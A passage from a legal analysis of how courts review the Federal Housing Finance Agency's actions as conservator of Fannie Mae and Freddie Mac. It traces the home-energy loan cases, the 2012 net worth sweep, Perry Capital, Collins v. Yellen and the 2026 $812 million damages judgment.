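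### Relabeling a regulation

The appeals courts said that an agency with both roles could not avoid review by calling a regulation a conservator's decision. Barkett wrote that the FHFA could not escape scrutiny by putting a "conservator stamp" on its actions, because the distinction between the roles would otherwise have no effect. Murguia likewise insisted that a court must analyze each challenged action.

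This is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the roles overlap so much. In the Florida case, *Leon County v. Federal Housing Finance Agency*, the trial judge, Hinkle (2011), thought that the regulator's duties and the conservator's powers were each "easily broad enough" to cover the PACE restrictions. He accepted that the FHFA had issued the July 2010 directive at least partly as regulator, since it included the home loan banks. But he saw no reason an agency could not act in both roles at once, or later repeat as conservator what it had first done as regulator. He thought the FHFA had done the latter in its February 2011 letter.

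Leon County objected that the letter was only a litigating position. Hinkle replied that this objection itself challenged a conservator's action, and that Congress had made no exception for improper motives. On his reasoning, an agency that had skipped notice and comment could reissue the same order as conservator after someone sued, and the suit would fail as long as a conservator could have made that decision. None of the appeals courts relied on the letter, but their tests would seldom stop an agency from doing this, because they depend mainly on what the agency ordered and who had to carry it out.

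A conservator's order binds only the companies in conservatorship, and presumably only until the conservatorship ends, so an agency that wants a lasting rule for a whole industry still has to go through notice and comment. An order that sacrificed Fannie Mae's finances to a wider public goal would also be harder to defend as preserving its assets. The courts' tests could give different results for general standards covering every mortgage the companies buy. Barkett would probably treat these standards as a regulation, while under Winter's two questions they would probably be immune.

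The practical argument for the broader immunity is that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages all the time, and a conservator could not manage them well if it had to hold a comment period before each change in what they buy. In California, the court-ordered rulemaking had run for more than a year without producing a final rule. But urgency was a weak excuse for the PACE directive, since the FHFA had spent over a year consulting other government agencies before issuing it.

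When one agency is both regulator and conservator, whether a court can act depends on which role the agency chooses. Judges will check that a conservator could make the decision, but where the two roles overlap, the agency in effect chooses whether anyone can challenge it. An AI agency with both roles would have the same choice.

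## The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac profit sweep: Perry Capital to Collins v. Yellen

In the home-energy loan cases, the FHFA could argue that it was protecting Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from losses. A much larger dispute began in August 2012, when the FHFA, as conservator, agreed that the two companies would pay nearly all their net worth to the Treasury every quarter. Shareholders argued that a conservator has no power to strip the assets of companies it is supposed to restore. Appeals courts disagreed about whether section 4617(f) barred that argument, and the Supreme Court held in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) that it did.

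### The rescue and the 10 percent dividend

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accounted for almost half of the American mortgage market in 2007. The next year, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Collins v. Mnuchin* (2018), they lost $108 billion, more than they had earned in the previous 37 years combined. They were still solvent, but many people feared they would default and drag down the housing market. The FHFA, which Congress had created less than two months earlier, became their conservator on September 6, 2008. The next day the Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion, which the company could draw on in any quarter when its liabilities exceeded its assets.

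In return the Treasury received a million senior preferred shares in each company. The Supreme Court described what came with them:

- a liquidation preference, which is the sum the Treasury would collect ahead of all other shareholders if the company went into liquidation. It started at $1 billion per company and rose by a dollar for every dollar the company drew;
- a cash dividend every quarter, at a yearly rate of 10 percent of the liquidation preference;
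- the right to buy up to 79.9 percent of the company's common stock at a nominal price;
- a fee for the Treasury's continuing support, which it chose not to collect.

The companies also could not pay a dividend to anyone else without the Treasury's consent.

The Treasury's initial $200 billion commitment looked too small within a year, so the Treasury doubled it in May 2009. That December, days before its authority to buy the companies' stock expired, the Treasury agreed to cover whatever they needed through 2012, after which a cap would return.

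When the companies could not pay the Treasury's dividend from their own cash, they drew the money from the Treasury. Each draw increased the liquidation preference, which increased the next dividend. Drawing $1 billion, for example, added $100 million to the annual dividend. By the middle of 2012 the companies had drawn over $187 billion and had used $26 billion of it to pay dividends to the Treasury. They now owed about $19 billion a year in dividends, a tenth of a liquidation preference of roughly $189 billion.

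### The August 2012 change

On August 17, 2012, the FHFA and the Treasury replaced the 10 percent dividend with the net worth sweep. Each quarter, each company would pay the Treasury all of its net worth (assets minus liabilities) above a reserve, or nothing if its net worth did not exceed the reserve. The reserve began at $3 billion per company and was to shrink to zero by 2018.

The companies would therefore no longer have to borrow from the Treasury in order to pay it. But they could not keep profits from good quarters to absorb losses in bad ones. The payments also did not reduce the Treasury's liquidation preference, so the Treasury could collect more than it had put in and still have a claim to the full preference.

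In 2013 the companies paid $130 billion, compared with the roughly $19 billion they would have owed under the old formula. Later payments were much smaller, but the total for 2013 through 2016 was about $200 billion. The Supreme Court estimated that this was at least $124 billion more than the old formula would have required.

### *Perry Capital*: what a conservator "may" do

In 2013, hedge funds, mutual funds and insurance companies that owned stock in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac sued, asking a court in Washington to cancel the sweep. The trial judge dismissed the case, and in February 2017 the D.C. Circuit affirmed most of that ruling by two votes to one in *Perry Capital LLC v. Mnuchin* (Millett, Ginsburg and Brown, 2017). Judges Patricia Millett and Douglas Ginsburg wrote for the majority, and Judge Janice Rogers Brown dissented on section 4617(f).

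Everyone accepted the rule from the Dr Pepper case that the clause does not protect an agency that exceeds its powers. The funds argued that the Recovery Act requires a conservator to preserve a company's assets and make it financially sound, and that the sweep did the opposite.

Millett and Ginsburg answered that the act imposes no such duty. It lists steps the FHFA "may" take as conservator, such as preserving assets, and uses "shall" where Congress wanted to compel something, as when a receiver must liquidate. They concluded that Congress had permitted the FHFA to return the companies to private operation but had not required it to. They considered renegotiating a dividend and securing access to capital ordinary parts of running a troubled company.

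The judges held that even if the FHFA had a duty to preserve assets, it had no duty to restore the companies to their old condition, in which they built up capital and paid dividends to all shareholders. The funds had conceded that the original 2008 agreements were lawful. Those agreements already gave the Treasury large dividends and a veto over payments to other shareholders, so the dispute was about how much the Treasury should get.

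The funds also had evidence about what officials knew. Fannie Mae had told the FHFA and the Treasury in the summer of 2012 that the two companies would need less than $9 billion more to pay their dividends through 2022. Officials also knew that the companies might soon record large one-time gains from tax assets, the kind of windfall that the Treasury collected in 2013. The government pointed to securities filings in which the companies predicted that they could not afford the 10 percent dividend in the long run. It could also point out that the companies paid $15.8 billion under the sweep in 2015, when the old formula would have required $19 billion.

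The majority did not resolve this disagreement. It reasoned that nothing in the Recovery Act limits a conservator to financially necessary measures, and that the FHFA's motives do not affect whether it had the power to act. The funds' lawyer had weakened the evidence by saying that the sweep would be just as unlawful if the companies had been losing money. The funds therefore lost before any court had decided whether the sweep was a sensible precaution or a way to capture profits that officials saw coming.

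The funds also lost against the Treasury, although section 4617(f) does not mention the Treasury. They argued that it had no authority to agree to the sweep because its power to buy the companies' stock had expired in 2009. Millett and Ginsburg replied that a contract has at least two parties, so a court could not cancel the Treasury's agreement without canceling the FHFA's, which would "affect" the conservator. On this reasoning, the clause can protect another agency that makes a deal with a conservator, even if that agency is accused of exceeding its own authority.

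The funds also alleged that the Treasury had dictated the sweep, although the Recovery Act forbids any other agency to direct the FHFA. The judges dismissed this claim because the funds asserted a conclusion without supporting facts. They did not say that better-supported allegations would fail.

### Brown's dissent

Brown started from the word "or" in "conservator or receiver". The FHFA may choose either role, but appointing a receiver ends a conservatorship, so the agency cannot hold both roles at once. The act lists separate powers for each, and in Brown's view an agency that calls itself a conservator cannot use a receiver's powers.

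She thought the FHFA had done so, based on officials' statements. In 2008 the agency's director described conservatorship as a way of "returning the entities to normal business operations". In August 2012 the Treasury announced that the sweep would "expedite the wind down" of the two companies, and the FHFA's acting director, Edward DeMarco, used the same phrase before Congress the next spring. Winding up a firm's affairs is a receiver's job. The label mattered because in a real receivership creditors would have received notice and been paid in a fixed order, and the companies would have had a new chance to challenge the appointment.

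The majority rejected the charge of disguised liquidation on the facts. In the four years after the sweep began, the companies bought at least 11 million mortgages, and Fannie Mae issued more than $1.5 trillion in mortgage-backed securities. A firm in liquidation does not take on new business at that rate. The majority was right on this point, and Brown's claim that the companies were in "de facto liquidation" was the weakest part of her opinion.

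Brown's other argument, that a conservator is supposed to "preserve and conserve" a company's assets, is harder to answer. A company can operate at full capacity while someone takes those assets away. From 2008 to 2015 the two companies paid the Treasury $241.2 billion, more than the $187.5 billion they had drawn, and they still owed the full $187.5 billion. Brown also used the FHFA's own statements against it. In a 2011 regulation, the agency said that letting payments to shareholders deplete a company in conservatorship "would be inconsistent with the agency's statutory goals". After the sweep began, it described the companies in another lawsuit as "effectively balance-sheet insolvent". Brown wrote that "Conservation is not a synonym for nationalization", and "nationalization" describes the facts better than "liquidation" does.

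The majority and Brown also disagreed about a provision on which the Supreme Court later decided *Collins*. The Recovery Act lets the FHFA take any authorized action that it "determines is in the best interests of the regulated entity or the Agency". The majority read this as permission to put taxpayers ahead of shareholders. Brown read it more narrowly. A conservator is ordinarily a fiduciary, who must act for another's benefit and may not profit from dealing with that person's property. She thought the words "or the Agency" lifted only the ban on self-interested deals, so that the FHFA could arrange a government loan that also protected the government, but left a conservator's other duties in place. She pointed out that courts had required the FDIC to stay within its role even though its statute contains nearly the same words.

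Brown predicted that investors would charge more for capital if a conservator could take a company's profits without review, and that the extra cost would be highest in a crisis, when troubled firms most need outside money. The majority could respond that in 2008 private investors were unwilling to provide the money at all.

### The Fifth Circuit's contrary ruling

Three other shareholders brought a similar suit in Texas in 2016. A Fifth Circuit panel ruled against them on the statute in July 2018, with Judge Don Willett dissenting on that point. The full court reheard the case, *Collins v. Mnuchin*, and on September 6, 2019, nine of its sixteen judges sided with the shareholders in an opinion by Willett (2019).

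Willett based his reading on the structure of the statute. One set of provisions gives the FHFA general powers as conservator or receiver, such as operating the company. Another gives a conservator the specific power to do what is necessary to make the company sound and what is appropriate to preserve its assets. If the general power to operate a company covered everything short of formal liquidation, the specific provision would add little. Willett wrote that a conservator's specific powers "don't vanish in the glare of the more general ones". He concluded that the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the FHFA exceeded its powers when it transferred the companies' future value to a single shareholder, the Treasury.

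The ruling reversed a dismissal but did not declare the sweep unlawful. It would have let the shareholders collect evidence and try to prove their case. The result differed greatly from *Perry Capital* because the evidence about the 2012 forecasts would have mattered.

The D.C. Circuit and the Fifth Circuit agreed that a court may step in when the FHFA exceeds its powers. They disagreed about how to describe the power at issue, much as judges had in the bank cases about withheld deposits and the Katy Plaza sale. The sweep falls within a power to operate the companies, but a plan to give away the companies' assets might exceed a power to preserve them.

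### Part II of *Collins*

The Supreme Court decided Collins v. Yellen on June 23, 2021. Justice Samuel Alito addressed section 4617(f) in Part II of his opinion, and all nine justices joined that part.

Alito wrote that the clause protects the FHFA when it exercises its "powers or functions" as a conservator or receiver, but "imposes no restrictions" on a court when the agency exceeds them. He cited decisions from seven federal appeals courts that had reached the same conclusion, including *Leon County* and *County of Sonoma* from the home-energy litigation. A judge therefore has to decide what the FHFA's powers are before dismissing a case under the clause.

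Alito next considered a conservator's powers, and his view was closer to Brown's and Willett's than to that of the majority in *Perry Capital*. He wrote that a conservator's actions "must be" necessary to make the company sound and appropriate to preserve its assets, and that the conservator's "mission is rehabilitation". He did not rely on the difference between "may" and "shall". If he had stopped there, the shareholders would have had a good argument.

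But Alito thought an FHFA conservatorship differs from an ordinary one because of the words "or the Agency". These words allow the FHFA to rehabilitate a company in a way that is not best for the company but is good for the agency "and, by extension, the public it serves". He called this feature "fatal to the shareholders' statutory claim".

Alito then applied it to August 2012. To pay their dividends, the companies had repeatedly drawn on the Treasury's commitment, which was due to be capped again at the end of the year. The Treasury's authority to buy more stock had already expired. If nothing changed, dividends might use up money that the companies would need in a bad quarter. The sweep removed that risk. Alito thought the FHFA "could have reasonably concluded" that this served people who depend on a stable mortgage market, whatever its effect on shareholders.

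The shareholders argued that the companies were about to become profitable, so taking all their earnings made future draws on Treasury funds more likely. Alito answered that this depended on speculative forecasts. The companies had repeatedly needed the Treasury's money to pay their dividends, so the FHFA could prefer a plan it considered safer.

The shareholders also argued that the companies could have stopped paying dividends in cash and let the liquidation preference grow instead, which would have required no draws. The D.C. Circuit had said the agreements gave the companies this option, but Alito read the stock certificates as requiring cash. If a company did not pay in cash, its preference would grow and its dividend rate would rise from 10 to 12 percent until it caught up, so the debt would only have been postponed.

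Finally, the shareholders argued that the sweep was a step toward liquidation, which only a receiver may carry out. Like the D.C. Circuit, Alito rejected this argument because the companies had kept "operating at full steam" and nothing suggested that they were closing down.

He added that the Court did not need to decide whether the sweep was a good business decision, because the FHFA had not exceeded its powers.

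All nine justices agreed on this point, although they divided sharply over the rest of the case. Justice Elena Kagan, who objected to much of Alito's constitutional reasoning, wrote that the FHFA had "wielded its authority within statutory limits". Because the Court was unanimous, shareholders have little reason to expect a change in its membership to help them. They would need Congress to amend the Recovery Act.

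### How much of the limit is left

If a conservator may act in its own best interests and decides for itself what those are, a court has little left to enforce.

The provision covers actions "authorized by this section". The FHFA can justify an authorized action by saying that it serves the agency's own interests, but that judgment does not give it power to take a new kind of action. If the FHFA as conservator started selling Fannie Mae's assets to close the company, a court could still find that the agency was doing a receiver's job. If the FHFA made the company pay for a highway, the agency would struggle to describe the payment as any form of rehabilitation.

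The limit is much weaker when the FHFA acts within the mortgage business. Suppose it told the two companies to buy loans at a loss in towns where banks had stopped lending. Before *Collins*, shareholders could have argued that a conservator must preserve assets and may not spend them on a public purpose. Now the FHFA could answer that it was supporting a stable mortgage market, the same public benefit that justified the sweep.

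Part of the difficulty is that Alito treated the agency's interests as the public's, while the statute refers to the best interests of "the Agency", not the public. Read literally, that could include the FHFA's budget or reputation, and a court would hardly want to protect a decision to spend a company's money on those. Alito's reading avoids that result. But the provision gives no standard for measuring the public's interest or weighing it against a company's survival, so a judge can do little more than ask whether the agency's view was reasonable.

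A conservator could still fail the reasonableness test by making a decision that no sensible person would connect with the mortgage market. In *Collins*, though, the justices applied the test to a complaint, before the shareholders could use evidence to challenge the FHFA's explanation. The shareholders alleged that officials knew the companies' finances would improve. Alito treated this as a disagreement about forecasts, which the agency was entitled to win. Shareholders who need internal documents to show that a decision was unreasonable will usually have their case dismissed before they can get them.

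It is also odd that Alito described the sweep in Part II as a "path of rehabilitation", because a few lines later he acknowledged that it "made certain" the companies could never build up capital, repay the Treasury and leave conservatorship.

The FHFA and the Treasury could change the profit sweep, and they did. In December 2017 they restored each company's $3 billion reserve. In September 2019 they raised the reserves to $25 billion for Fannie Mae and $20 billion for Freddie Mac. In January 2021 they suspended the quarterly payments until the companies had rebuilt their capital, which the agencies expected to take years. But the shareholders could not force any of these changes. In exchange for each one, the Treasury's liquidation preference grew as the companies kept more of their money.

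The case for giving a conservator this much freedom is strongest during an emergency. In 2008 taxpayers took a risk that private investors refused, and a lawsuit over the terms could have frightened the lenders whom the rescue was meant to reassure. That argument was weaker by 2012, when the companies had just earned more than the dividend in a quarter. But the clause has no end date, so it protects a decision made in the fourth year of a conservatorship as fully as one made in the first week.

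*Collins* may also affect banks. Alito treated the words "or the Agency" as distinctive to an FHFA conservatorship and did not discuss the nearly identical words in the FDIC's statute, which Brown had pointed out. A bank's shareholders could argue that the FDIC has a different tradition, in which a conservator has a duty to minimize the bank's losses. The FDIC could answer that Congress used almost the same language in both laws, so the words should mean the same thing.

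### Why the justices heard the constitutional claim

The shareholders also argued that the Recovery Act violated the separation of powers by giving the FHFA a single director whom the President could remove only "for cause". In their view, the President must be able to control the officials who carry out the law. A year before *Collins*, the Supreme Court had struck down a similar protection for the head of another financial agency in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020).

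Section 4617(f) did not stop this constitutional claim. Alito applied the clause only to the statutory claim and did not discuss whether it could bar the constitutional one. The usual explanation is that Congress cannot give an agency a power that the Constitution forbids, so an agency that violates the Constitution is not exercising one of its lawful powers. For this reason, the D.C. Circuit's rule from the Dr Pepper case refers to "constitutionally permitted" powers, and Millett and Ginsburg wrote that the Recovery Act does not prevent constitutional claims. *Webster v. Doe*, the case of the dismissed intelligence technician, supports the same conclusion.

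The government relied on a different provision, under which a conservator takes over the rights that stockholders have "with respect to the regulated entity". If that included the right to bring this claim, only the FHFA could have challenged its own director's job protection. The Supreme Court held that the provision transfers only the rights people have as stockholders. The right to a government with properly separated powers belongs to everyone, and these shareholders could assert it because the sweep had cost them money.

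Since the government agreed that the removal restriction was unconstitutional, the justices appointed a lawyer to defend it. He argued that a conservator stands in the place of a private company and so does not exercise the executive power that a President must control. Alito replied that the FHFA differs from an ordinary conservator because it can put the public's interests ahead of the company's and because section 4617(f) protects its business decisions from review. This freedom, which had defeated the statutory claim in Part II of his opinion, helped to show that the FHFA's director must answer to the President.

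Seven justices held the restriction unconstitutional. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Stephen Breyer dissented, partly because the FHFA supervised only 13 government-sponsored institutions and had far less power over private people than the agency in *Seila Law*.

### Why it brought the shareholders so little

The shareholders wanted the courts to undo the sweep and return the money to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but winning the constitutional argument did not achieve this.

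The January 2021 agreement ended the sweep a month after the justices heard the case, so there was no sweep left to enjoin and only payments already made were at issue. An acting director had approved the sweep in 2012, and the Supreme Court read the Recovery Act as letting the President remove an acting director at any time. The original decision therefore did not have the constitutional defect, and the shareholders could complain only about later, Senate-confirmed directors who had kept the sweep going.

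Even those directors' actions were not void. They had taken office lawfully and had authority to do the job, although the law wrongly protected them from removal. To get any relief, the shareholders would have to show that the protection itself had harmed them. Alito gave the examples of a President who tries to fire a director but loses in court, and a President who says publicly that he would fire the director if the statute allowed it.

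The shareholders had a particular problem because the FHFA had made the agreement with the Treasury, whose Secretary the President can dismiss at will. The President could therefore have blocked the sweep through the Treasury. Kagan thought the Fifth Circuit had already said this in 2019 and that the case could end quickly.

Justice Neil Gorsuch objected to this approach to remedies. He would have treated the confirmed directors' actions as void, as the Court does when someone holds an office unlawfully. He asked how a judge could find out what a President would have done under a different law, short of questioning the President or his closest staff. He suspected the justices had retreated because so much money had already changed hands. Kagan answered that a remedy should put people where they would have been without the violation. If the President supported the sweep all along, canceling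 it would leave the shareholders better off than that.

Both points have force, but Alito's test is very hard to satisfy in practice. For example, the Fifth Circuit (2025) recounted a Texas bank case in which Burgess challenged an FDIC enforcement proceeding. The trial judge thought his removal claims "have merit" but refused an injunction on them because he had "provided no evidence" that the removal restriction had harmed him.

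The Supreme Court sent *Collins* back to the lower courts to decide whether the restriction on removing the agency's director had harmed the shareholders. According to one opinion in the Fifth Circuit's 2022 decision, the appeals judges could easily settle that question themselves, because the President could have stopped the sweep through the Treasury. The Fifth Circuit instead sent the question to the trial court, which ruled that the shareholders had not plausibly alleged any harm from the restriction.

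On October 12, 2023, a Fifth Circuit panel affirmed the trial court's decision. Smith (2023) wrote the opinion, having joined Willett's four years earlier. This time section 4617(f) also counted against the shareholders' constitutional complaint. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Collins v. Treasury* (2023), the shareholders wanted an order requiring the FHFA to take specific steps as conservator to put them where they would have been without the restriction. The panel held that such an order would "affect" the agency's functions as conservator, and that section 4617(f) therefore barred their claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. It also upheld the dismissal of a new claim that the FHFA's funding was unconstitutional. The trial court had found that this claim fell outside what the higher courts had sent back.

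Justice Clarence Thomas anticipated a similar problem in a 2021 footnote. He wrote that if the shareholders had used the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge the sweep as arbitrary because officials misunderstood the President's power, the justices would have had to consider how section 4617(f) applied.

The 2023 ruling can be reconciled with the rule that the clause does not protect unconstitutional action. The constitutional defect lay in the director's job protection, not in the sweep itself, and Alito had held that the directors had authority to carry out the sweep. An order reversing it would therefore have interfered with a power that the FHFA had. A plaintiff would have a better argument for an injunction if the Constitution prohibited the conservator's action itself, such as searching private homes without a warrant.

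The ruling still shows a practical weakness in constitutional claims against a conservator. A court can hear the claim and agree with it, but almost any order reversing a completed decision will affect the conservator's work. After seven years of litigation, the three shareholders had established that a President may dismiss the FHFA's director at will but had recovered nothing from the sweep. Other shareholders, who sued for damages for breach of contract, did better.

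## The $812 million judgment: damages where injunctions are barred

The three shareholders in *Collins* wanted a court to reverse the net worth sweep. A larger group of investors had already lost a similar argument in *Perry Capital*, but the D.C. Circuit let them pursue a claim for damages. On July 24, 2026, the same court upheld an $812 million judgment in their favor. According to KTMC, a law firm that represented some of them, no other claim against the sweep has succeeded.

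### From the 2017 remand to the judgment

The investors had filed two lawsuits in 2013, a class action and a suit by an investment fund and several insurance companies. The investors owned mainly junior preferred stock, which ranks behind the Treasury's senior preferred shares but ahead of common stock.

In February 2017, the D.C. Circuit rejected the shareholders' challenge to the FHFA's powers but held that section 4617(f) did not prevent them from seeking damages for breach of contract. The FHFA had argued that the Recovery Act displaced the state contract law that such a claim would rely on. The judges disagreed, because the act lets a conservator repudiate burdensome contracts within a reasonable time after the takeover. A conservator would not need that power if the takeover itself had released the companies from their contracts.

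Judge Royce Lamberth of the federal trial court in Washington then narrowed the case to one claim, for breach of the duty of good faith that state law reads into contracts. The first trial ended on November 7, 2022, with a deadlocked jury. On August 14, 2023, a second jury found for the shareholders and awarded them $612.4 million:

- $299.4 million for Fannie Mae's junior preferred stock;
- $281.8 million for Freddie Mac's junior preferred stock;
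- $31.2 million for Freddie Mac's common stock.

Prejudgment interest brought the total to $812 million. The FHFA asked Lamberth to set the verdict aside, and he refused in *Berkley Insurance Co., et al. v. Federal Housing Finance Agency, et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Judge Douglas Ginsburg, who had co-written *Perry Capital*, wrote the decision affirming the judgment, *Fairholme Funds, Inc v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (published by FindLaw).

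It is unclear whether the FHFA has sought further review. In *Litigator of the Week*, a week after the ruling, Todd (2026) asked the shareholders' lead lawyer, Hamish Hume, which of the agency's arguments had been most worrying. Hume said he would rather wait to answer until the courts had denied any petitions for rehearing or Supreme Court review. The ordinary deadline to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case was October 22, 2026, but a justice can extend it by up to 60 days, and a request for rehearing would postpone it further.

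### The duty of good faith

Because a contract cannot provide for every situation, state law adds an implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. Under this covenant, neither side may act arbitrarily or unreasonably and so deprive the other of what it reasonably expected from the bargain. Delaware law governed the claims about Fannie Mae and Virginia law governed those about Freddie Mac, but Ginsburg found no difference that mattered between the two states' laws.

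A share is a contract between a company and the share's owner. Its terms include the stock certificate, the charter, the bylaws and the corporate law under which the company operates. Because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have federal charters, the contract also included the Recovery Act, with its provision letting the FHFA act in the best interests of "the Agency". Hume accepted that this gave the FHFA discretion to put the public ahead of shareholders. The shareholders argued that the FHFA still had to use that discretion reasonably, and that no investor could have expected a conservator to give the Treasury all future profits.

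Evidence that had made no difference in *Perry Capital* and *Collins* mattered in the damages case. Two weeks before the announcement, the FHFA and the Treasury received a report showing that the companies' profits in the latest quarter had exceeded the 10 percent dividend. They responded with a "renewed push" to put the sweep in place. Witnesses called it "unprecedented". Hume told Todd that the agency had written no memo on whether the sweep was necessary, and that the real motive was to capture record profits and keep the companies from rebuilding their capital. That is an advocate's account, and the first jury could not agree on a verdict. But the second jury decided after a trial at which the FHFA's former acting director testified, whereas the judges in *Perry Capital* and *Collins* had ruled without weighing the evidence.

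The FHFA argued that the contract left no gap for an implied duty to fill. Under both states' laws, a party generally cannot breach the duty by doing what the contract authorizes, and the Recovery Act authorized the FHFA to act in its own interests. Ginsburg answered that the act gives the agency broad discretion without any standard for using it, and that the duty matters most in such cases. He quoted a Delaware court's view that sole discretion "provides more reason for the implied covenant to apply, not less".

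The same broad discretion had defeated the claims of the *Collins* shareholders and of the owners of Franklin Savings, who sued in tort under a statute that excludes claims over discretionary decisions even when officials abuse their discretion. In contract law, however, abusing discretion is itself a breach.

The agency also called the suit premature, because the companies had not owed anyone a dividend in 2012 and might never have declared one. Lamberth had dismissed as premature a related claim about what shareholders would receive if the companies were liquidated, which had not happened. The D.C. Circuit held that the duty of good faith is different because it applies continuously. Any breach occurred in August 2012, when the FHFA removed any possibility of a dividend.

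### Why *Collins* did not bar the claim

On appeal, the FHFA mainly argued that the Supreme Court had already settled the matter in *Collins*. The justices held in that case that the agency "could have reasonably concluded" that the sweep served the public, and they described its business decisions as protected from judicial review. The agency contended that a jury could not then find the same decision arbitrary or unreasonable. At oral argument in April 2026, the agency's lawyer emphasized its clear authority to act in its own interest, according to *FHFA Says High Court Ruling Dooms Shareholder Verdict* (Foretek, 2026).

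Ginsburg replied that the two cases involved different questions about reasonableness. The justices asked whether the FHFA could reasonably have thought that the sweep served the public, because that determined whether the sweep was within the agency's powers. The jury asked whether the sweep violated what shareholders could reasonably have expected when they made their contract. A decision can be within an agency's powers and still violate those expectations, just as a hospital may have good medical reasons to cancel an order for beds and still owe the manufacturer for breaking the contract.

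Lamberth instructed the jurors that the Recovery Act informed the shareholders' contracts and that the FHFA could act in the public's interest. They could find a breach only if the agency had used that authority in a way that arbitrarily or unreasonably violated the shareholders' expectations.

The remaining question was whether damages would "restrain or affect" the FHFA's powers under section 4617(f). A ruling that the FHFA had no power to adopt the sweep would have forced the agency to abandon it and prevented another one. Ginsburg reasoned that an award of damages neither requires the agency to undo anything nor prevents it from doing the same again.

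Freddie Mac's finances since Lamberth entered the judgment in March 2024 support him. The company no longer sends its profits to the Treasury in cash, but the Treasury's liquidation preference keeps growing. It rose from $125.9 billion to $137.5 billion in the year to September 2025, according to Freddie Mac's *Third Quarter 2025 Financial Results* (2025). By then Freddie Mac had drawn $71.6 billion from the Treasury during the conservatorship and paid it $119.7 billion in dividends.

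A large judgment arguably affects a conservator by making it more cautious, but so does nearly any liability. In *Coit*, the Supreme Court refused to read the same words, "restrain or affect," as barring courts from deciding what a failed institution owed.

### Measuring the loss

Lamberth did not let the shareholders claim the dividends they might have received without the sweep. The companies could not pay dividends without the Treasury's consent, and he thought it too speculative to assume they would ever have paid any. But he let the shareholders claim the fall in the value of their shares, because a chance of future dividends has a market price even if no dividend is certain.

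On August 17, 2012, the day of the announcement, the common and junior preferred shares of the two companies lost about $1.6 billion in value. The shareholders offered that figure as the measure of harm, and the jury awarded a little over a third of it. The FHFA raised three objections on appeal:

- **The price recovered.** The shares regained some of their value in the following weeks. But the agency's own expert had listed other possible causes, such as better forecasts for the companies and the dismissal of a securities fraud suit against Freddie Mac.
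- **The harm had not lasted.** The shareholders' expert, Dr. Mason, testified that it had, and the agency offered nothing to rebut him.
- **Something else caused the drop.** The same agreement made the companies shrink their mortgage portfolios by 15 percent a year instead of 10. Witnesses testified that this mattered much less than the sweep.

The D.C. Circuit's answers mainly show that a jury could accept the $1.6 billion figure, not that it was the best estimate. A one-day fall in share price reflects only what investors knew and believed that day. If officials expected large profits and investors did not, the shares were already underpriced before the announcement, and the fall understated the shareholders' loss.

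The money also did not necessarily go to the people who owned the shares in August 2012. The classes consisted of investors who held stock when Lamberth certified the classes in December 2021, and anyone who later bought it from them. A shareholder who sold the day after the announcement got nothing, but the person who bought those shares at a low price could collect if they kept them. Hollier (2026) reported in *FHFA Appeals Jury Award in Shareholder Lawsuit* that the FHFA called this an unjustified windfall for buyers who had known about the sweep.

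Ginsburg rejected the objection, relying on a commercial statute shared by Delaware and Virginia that gives the buyer of a security "all rights in the security" that the seller had. Delaware courts distinguish injuries to the stock from injuries to its holder. A claim that someone lied to an investor to make a sale is personal and stays with that investor. The sweep injured the stock itself by removing the possibility of dividends, so the claim passed to each new owner. No Virginia court had decided the question, but he expected Virginia to follow Delaware.

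This reading of the statute is sound, but it makes the judgment poor compensation. The judgment works equally well as a penalty for the agency whoever receives the money.

### The $48 billion that the clause still barred

The investment fund and the insurers asked for a far larger sum, about $48 billion by their expert's estimate, as restitution of the prices originally paid for their shares, plus interest. Lamberth refused because he read *Perry Capital* as barring every remedy except a money judgment, and he regarded this request as rescission of the shareholders' contracts, which is equitable relief.

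The D.C. Circuit reached the same result for a different reason. It held that whether section 4617(f) bars a remedy depends on the remedy's effect on the conservator, not on whether the remedy is equitable. The shareholders would have given up their shares in exchange for the $48 billion, so the order would have ended their contracts with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and changed how the companies were financed. Their own expert had testified that it would unwind the contracts entirely. The court therefore held that section 4617(f) barred the order, rejecting the shareholders' argument that the FHFA would only have to pay money.

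Ginsburg took this test from *Jacobs v. FHFA* (2018), in which the Third Circuit wrote that "the focus is not on the form of requested relief, but its effect". The shareholders in that case also asked for money, including damages, and the Third Circuit refused because the awards would "unravel" the 2012 agreement and reverse the payments made under it. But it said an appropriate claim for breach of contract could go ahead. An award that reverses the sweep is therefore barred even if it is called damages, while a court can order compensation for a share's lost value because the Treasury keeps what it received.

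The test fits the older bank cases, in which courts treated attaching a deposit or undoing a sale as equivalent to an injunction. But in *Jacobs* the Third Circuit also objected that the awards would "prevent or at least deter" the agency from continuing the sweep, which is hard to reconcile with the $812 million judgment. If deterrence alone were enough, the clause would bar most damages. The D.C. Circuit quoted the phrase with approval when it rejected restitution, but did not ask whether its own judgment might deter the FHFA. The two decisions are consistent only if deterrence counts as an additional reason to refuse an award that would also undo something the agency has done.

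The investors also sought the same $48 billion as reliance damages, which repay what someone spent because of a contract. Ginsburg rejected that claim under contract law, not under section 4617(f). The sum was 30 times the $1.6 billion that the shareholders said they had lost, and damages should not leave people better off than if the other side had kept its promise. The D.C. Circuit therefore never decided whether the size of an award alone could "affect" a conservator.

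### The takings claims

In *Fairholme Funds v. United States* (2022), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most suits for money against the United States, rejected the shareholders' Fifth Amendment claim that the sweep took their property without payment. In 2013 Hume would have predicted that they would win on this claim. In August 2025 the court followed *Fairholme* in a suit by two investors who held stock in both companies.

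According to Orrick's (2025) summary of the reasoning, Congress had given the FHFA broad authority as conservator, including authority to put public interests ahead of the shareholders'. Once in conservatorship, the companies therefore had no property right that could keep the government from taking their net worth.

Franklin's owners lost their takings claim on similar grounds, since anyone who buys an insured savings institution knows that regulators may seize it. This reasoning is harsher for shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, because Congress added the words "or the Agency" to their statute in July 2008, after the companies had sold much of their stock. Investors who bought earlier knew that a regulator might take control, but they could hardly have known that it would be free to act against the companies' interests.

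### How well damages replace an injunction

The appellate ruling came nearly 14 years after the sweep was announced. By the end of 2022, the companies had paid the Treasury $151.2 billion more than they would have owed under the old dividend. The judgment equals about 0.5 percent of that amount.

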